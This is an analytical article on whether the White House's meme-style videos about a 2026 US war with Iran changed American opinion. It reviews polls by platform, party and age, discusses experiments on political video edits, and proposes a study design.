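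Opponents can make up a large part of the audience for such posts. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans about Trump's AI-generated video of himself dumping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet. Half of Democrats had seen it, compared with 30% of Republicans. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to approve of it.

A former White House official told NBC News that the administration's accounts had a licence to "attract new eyeballs and make the political class uncomfortable", and that, judging by the numbers, this was working. If discomfort is one of the aims, a video can succeed by outraging viewers without winning their support for the war.

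### The polls before and after the montage

Presidents often gain support when a war or an international crisis begins, which political scientists call a rally-round-the-flag effect. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's by 39 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026), a University of Maryland review of American polls from March and April 2026, found no rally that reached majority support. Trump's average approval in the New York Times tracker was 41% just before the war and 39% on 7 April.

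*Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (Lange, 2026) reported the lowest early figure for the war itself, 27% approval in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 1 March. Three weeks later, Pew Research Center questioned 3,524 adults in the largest survey to ask whether the war was right. *Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Shepard and Daniller, 2026) reported that 38% thought using force was the right decision and 59% the wrong one. A YouGov poll for The Economist on 10–13 April found 32% in favour of the war and 55% against.

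| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Subject of the question | In favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 March | Reuters/Ipsos | The US strikes | 27% | Lange |
| 28 February–2 March | Fox News | "The current U.S. military action" | 50% | Ramsay and Gallagher |
| 2–4 March | Marist | "United States military action" | 44% | Ramsay and Gallagher |
| 6–8 March | Quinnipiac | "The US military action" | 40% | Ramsay and Gallagher |
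| 13–15 March | Ipsos | "U.S. military strikes against Iran" | 38% | Ramsay and Gallagher |
| 16–22 March | Pew | Whether using force was right | 38% | Shepard and Daniller |
| 27–29 March | Reuters/Ipsos | "U.S. military strikes against Iran" | 35% | Ramsay and Gallagher |
| 10–13 April | Economist/YouGov | The war with Iran | 32% | YouGov |
| Released 29 July | Quinnipiac | Same trend question as in March | 30% | Ramsay and Gallagher |

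Approval in the Ipsos polls rose from 27% to 38% in the fortnight when most of the well-known videos appeared, but opposition grew too. In the earlier Ipsos poll, 43% of people disapproved and 29% were unsure. Opposition was at least 49% in all the polls that Ramsay and Gallagher compared. The most likely explanation is that people who had no opinion on the war's first weekend soon formed one, some in favor of the war and some against it.

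Wording accounts for some of the other differences. Ramsay and Gallagher found that the word "war" drew the least support, and most pollsters avoided it. The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question from the same pollster. Ipsos found that support fell three points in the second half of March, and Quinnipiac found that it fell ten points between early March and late July.

Support was higher when pollsters asked about particular targets. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, cited an OnMessage poll of 3 March in which 63% of likely voters backed strikes on Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile capacity. Much of the White House's footage shows missile launchers, so the videos advertised the part of the war that Americans already supported most before the first game clip appeared.

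Americans were much less sure why the country was fighting. In a Quinnipiac poll of 6–8 March, which began the day after the White House posted the montage, 62% thought the administration had not clearly explained its reasons. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 3,335 adults on 17–20 March, 66% called the conflict a war of choice and 34% a war of necessity, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Brutal Poll About Why He Started War* (2026). In April YouGov found that 57% did not understand Trump's objectives well, Ramsay and Gallagher report. The videos gave almost no reasons for the war, so they were unlikely to change this.

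Pollsters also asked about Trump's handling of the war, and the answers partly reflect people's general opinion of him. In Pew's survey, 37% approved and 61% disapproved. PBS News Hour's *Most Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of Iran war* (2026) reported that six in ten disapproved in a PBS/NPR/Marist poll in May.

These polls suggest that the videos are very unlikely to have won over large numbers of Americans. But support might have fallen further without them, or less far. The polls can't separate the effect of the videos from that of American casualties, the price of petrol and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which were all influencing opinion in the same weeks.

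There are also good explanations, unrelated to memes, for why public support for the war did not rally. Erin Hurley, a professor quoted by Georgetown University, argues that rallies happen when the president's account of events dominates the news and politicians of both parties support it. Trump had also skipped the public preparation that preceded the 2003 Iraq war, and his own side was divided. The Daily Beast reported that Joe Kent resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center in March, arguing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

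### What people thought of Trump's own posts

In their April poll, The Economist and YouGov also showed respondents six of Trump's Truth Social posts about the war. More people disapproved than approved of each one. In the least unpopular, from 6 March, Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender but promised to help rebuild its economy afterwards; 33% approved and 47% disapproved. The most unpopular was his Easter Sunday threat of a "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day"; 22% approved and 59% disapproved.

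Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 81% approved of the post demanding surrender, but only 66% approved of the one threatening power plants. An ABC/Washington Post poll found a stronger reaction to Trump's warning that "a whole civilization will die tonight", with three-quarters of people reacting negatively. Ramsay and Gallagher calculate that this group must have included almost half of Trump's supporters.

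These were written threats, and some were against things civilians depend on. The White House videos mostly showed strikes on military equipment and added jokes, so people might have liked them better. Still, the results suggest that Trump's supporters were less comfortable as his language became more violent, which is a reason to doubt that they wanted as much aggression as possible.

### Why X users were keener on the war

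In one poll, support for the military operation was higher among daily X users than among daily Facebook or TikTok users, which could seem to help the White House's case. Toufanian and Harty (2026) report the results in *Media Consumption and Views on the Iran War*. Their organisation, Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 12–16 March, with extra interviews in some groups. Daily X users supported the operation by 48% to 46%, while daily Facebook users opposed it by 46% to 43% and daily TikTok users opposed it by 53% to 37%.

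Daily X users may have supported the war more than daily TikTok users for reasons other than the videos, even though the montage drew its enormous view count on X. Toufanian and Harty note that X's algorithm promotes right-wing content and that 73% of its daily users actively look for news, the highest share on any platform. Among active news consumers, 44% supported the war, compared with 35% of people who let the news come to them. Age doesn't explain the difference between the platforms, because 58% of daily X users and 59% of daily TikTok users were 44 or younger.

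In the same survey, 83% of Republicans who watch Fox News supported the war, compared with 58% of those who don't. Fox may have persuaded some of its viewers, but presumably many people watch Fox, or use X, because they already agree with what they find there. The White House also posted its videos on TikTok, where daily users opposed the war by 16 points.

The two-point lead for the war among X users is also smaller than the poll's margin of error, which was 3.1 points for the full sample and larger for each group. The published results don't separate people who had seen the videos from people who hadn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because the platforms may have shown the videos mostly to people who liked Trump or enjoyed arguing with him.

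### Tests of similar videos

No pollster or researcher appears to have published a test of whether watching the montage, or any of the other Iran war videos, changed people's opinions. The closest is YouGov's October 2025 survey, in which 1,091 adult citizens were shown three AI-generated videos that Trump had posted. After watching the one with the fighter jet, 70% disapproved of his posting it and 19% approved. Among Republicans, 42% approved and 43% disapproved, and the word they chose most often to describe the video was "funny".

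The other two videos, one showing Barack Obama under arrest and the other showing Gaza with a golden statue of Trump, did nearly as badly overall. Republicans liked them slightly more, but fewer than half approved of either one.

The YouGov survey suggests such posts are unpopular, but it is weak evidence about the war videos. Trump was attacking Americans in two of the three videos it covered, whereas the montage celebrated the military. All three were AI-generated, and 62% of respondents disapproved of online videos made with AI, an objection that wouldn't apply to the montage. YouGov also had no comparison group. It asked whether Trump should have posted the videos, and someone can find a video tasteless but still view the cause a little more favorably after watching it.

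An experiment by Kevin Munger and Valerie Li shows how this could happen. They studied TikTok "edits", which, much like the montage, combine clips of a famous person with dramatic music and effects. In June 2024, they randomly assigned 2,303 American adults to watch edits of either celebrities or politicians (Dolan, 2025, *TikTok “edits” can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests*). Some of the political edits made Trump or Joe Biden look attractive, and others made him look powerful and intimidating, a style the researchers called "badass". A Republican Senate aide used the same word to praise the White House's war videos to NBC News.

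The "badass" edit raised people's warmth towards Trump by 3.1 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was fairly similar for Democrats and Republicans. Neither of Biden's edits had a significant effect, perhaps because Trump's were better made.

The result is the best available evidence that the montage could have done Trump some good. But people gave their ratings straight after watching, so the effect may have faded within hours. They also rated Trump rather than the war, and a viewer can warm to him without changing their mind about bombing Iran. The edits were mostly made by hobbyists and showed no real deaths, whereas the White House montage included real strikes.

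By contrast, the more recent *A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which an advertisement about policy made voters more favourable to her, while trendier clips encouraged sharing but did less to improve opinions. If the war videos worked like the trendier clips, the White House would see huge view counts and little change in the polls, which is what happened. But the same pattern would also appear if the videos did win support and bad news outweighed their effect.

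The experiment that would test whether the montage numbs viewers to deaths could also distinguish between these possibilities. Three randomly chosen groups would watch the montage, the strikes alone or neither. Researchers would need to add two more groups. One would watch an official explain the war's aims for 42 seconds, and the other would watch a news report showing the montage along with its critics, since many people first saw it that way.

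Everyone would then say whether they supported the war, how they felt about Trump and what they thought the war was for, and would answer the same questions again two weeks later. Comparing the montage with the plain strike footage would show what the film and game clips add. Responses from the group that saw the news report would test Steven Cheung's claim that critical coverage helped the White House.

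The experiment would need about 4,200 people in each group, or about 21,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in support at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that 38% of people support the war without seeing any video. Asking for opinions before the video as well as after would reduce the number needed, though some people might then stick to their first answer. To get a separate result for young men, researchers would have to recruit thousands of them. An experiment now would measure how the montage affects people after nine months of war, when many have already seen it or read about it.

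### Keeping Trump's supporters

RTÉ's *Missiles and movies* presented the videos as an appeal to Trump's base, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University took a similar view. The White House may have been trying to stop supporters from drifting away rather than to persuade the whole country, in which case flat national polls would not show that the videos failed.

Matthew Baum, a Harvard political scientist, told Coster and Reid that Trump's MAGA base is usually "ready to follow wherever he leads" but did not entirely support this war. Memes that had worked when supporters agreed with him might not work as well when they had doubts.

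Most Republicans did support the war. In Pew's survey 71% of Republicans and people who lean Republican thought using force was right, while 88% of their Democratic counterparts thought it was wrong. Leavitt promoted a Politico poll in which 81% of MAGA Republicans approved of the military action, and insisted that there was no "MAGA fracturing", according to Caldwell (2026), in *Do Trump’s Iran Strikes Poll Well?*

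Support for the war was weakest among young people, whom the videos seem to have been aimed at. In Pew's survey, only 49% of Republicans aged 18 to 29 approved of Trump's handling of the conflict, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Newswav reports that in a Quincy Institute poll, Trump voters under 30 favoured the war by 8 points, and those aged 30 to 49 by 26. NBC News found that two-thirds of all voters under 35 thought the United States should not have struck Iran, the highest share of any age group.

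An official nevertheless told Politico that "a lot of young people are actually somewhat supportive of this war" and that the White House wanted to give them content. Many young people could have supported the war even though most opposed it. The low figures for young Republicans also don't prove that the videos put them off, because they may have been just as doubtful before 4 March. A campaign aimed at reluctant supporters would reach people who approved of the war less than the rest of the party did.

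Some Trump supporters disliked the videos. The Daily Beast reported that the pardoned Capitol rioter who called them "cringe" also wrote that they appealed only to "boomers" who had been talked into the war by propaganda, and that other Trump voters agreed with him in the comments. A senior White House official also called the videos "cringe" and told MS NOW they were embarrassing. Cheung replied that the "memes will continue" and dismissed the critic as a junior employee, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Aides Are Secretly Sick of His Deranged War Circus*. These complaints show that the style divided Trump's supporters and staff, but not how many people held each view.

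Many Republicans who backed the war also wanted it to be short. YouGov found in mid-March that 56% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about the country getting too involved. In the Quincy Institute's poll, 79% of Trump's MAGA base would have supported him in declaring victory and ending the war quickly. The captions "Flawless Victory" and "UNDEFEATED" might have appealed to these people, since both present the war as already won, but that message would have become less convincing as the fighting went on.

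The polls can't show whether the videos kept the Republican base united behind the war. More than 90% of Republicans already backed the strikes on Iran's leaders and weapons in OnMessage's poll of 3 March, before the White House posted the *Call of Duty* video. In April YouGov found that support among MAGA Republicans had been mostly steady for a month, while support among other Republicans had fluctuated considerably. The second group is small, so its figures are less reliable.

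Steady MAGA support is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people choose whether to call themselves MAGA. If those who turn against Trump over the war stop using the label, approval among those who remain can stay high even as the movement shrinks. A better measure would come from surveying the same 2024 Trump voters repeatedly, starting before the first videos appeared, and asking them which videos they had seen.
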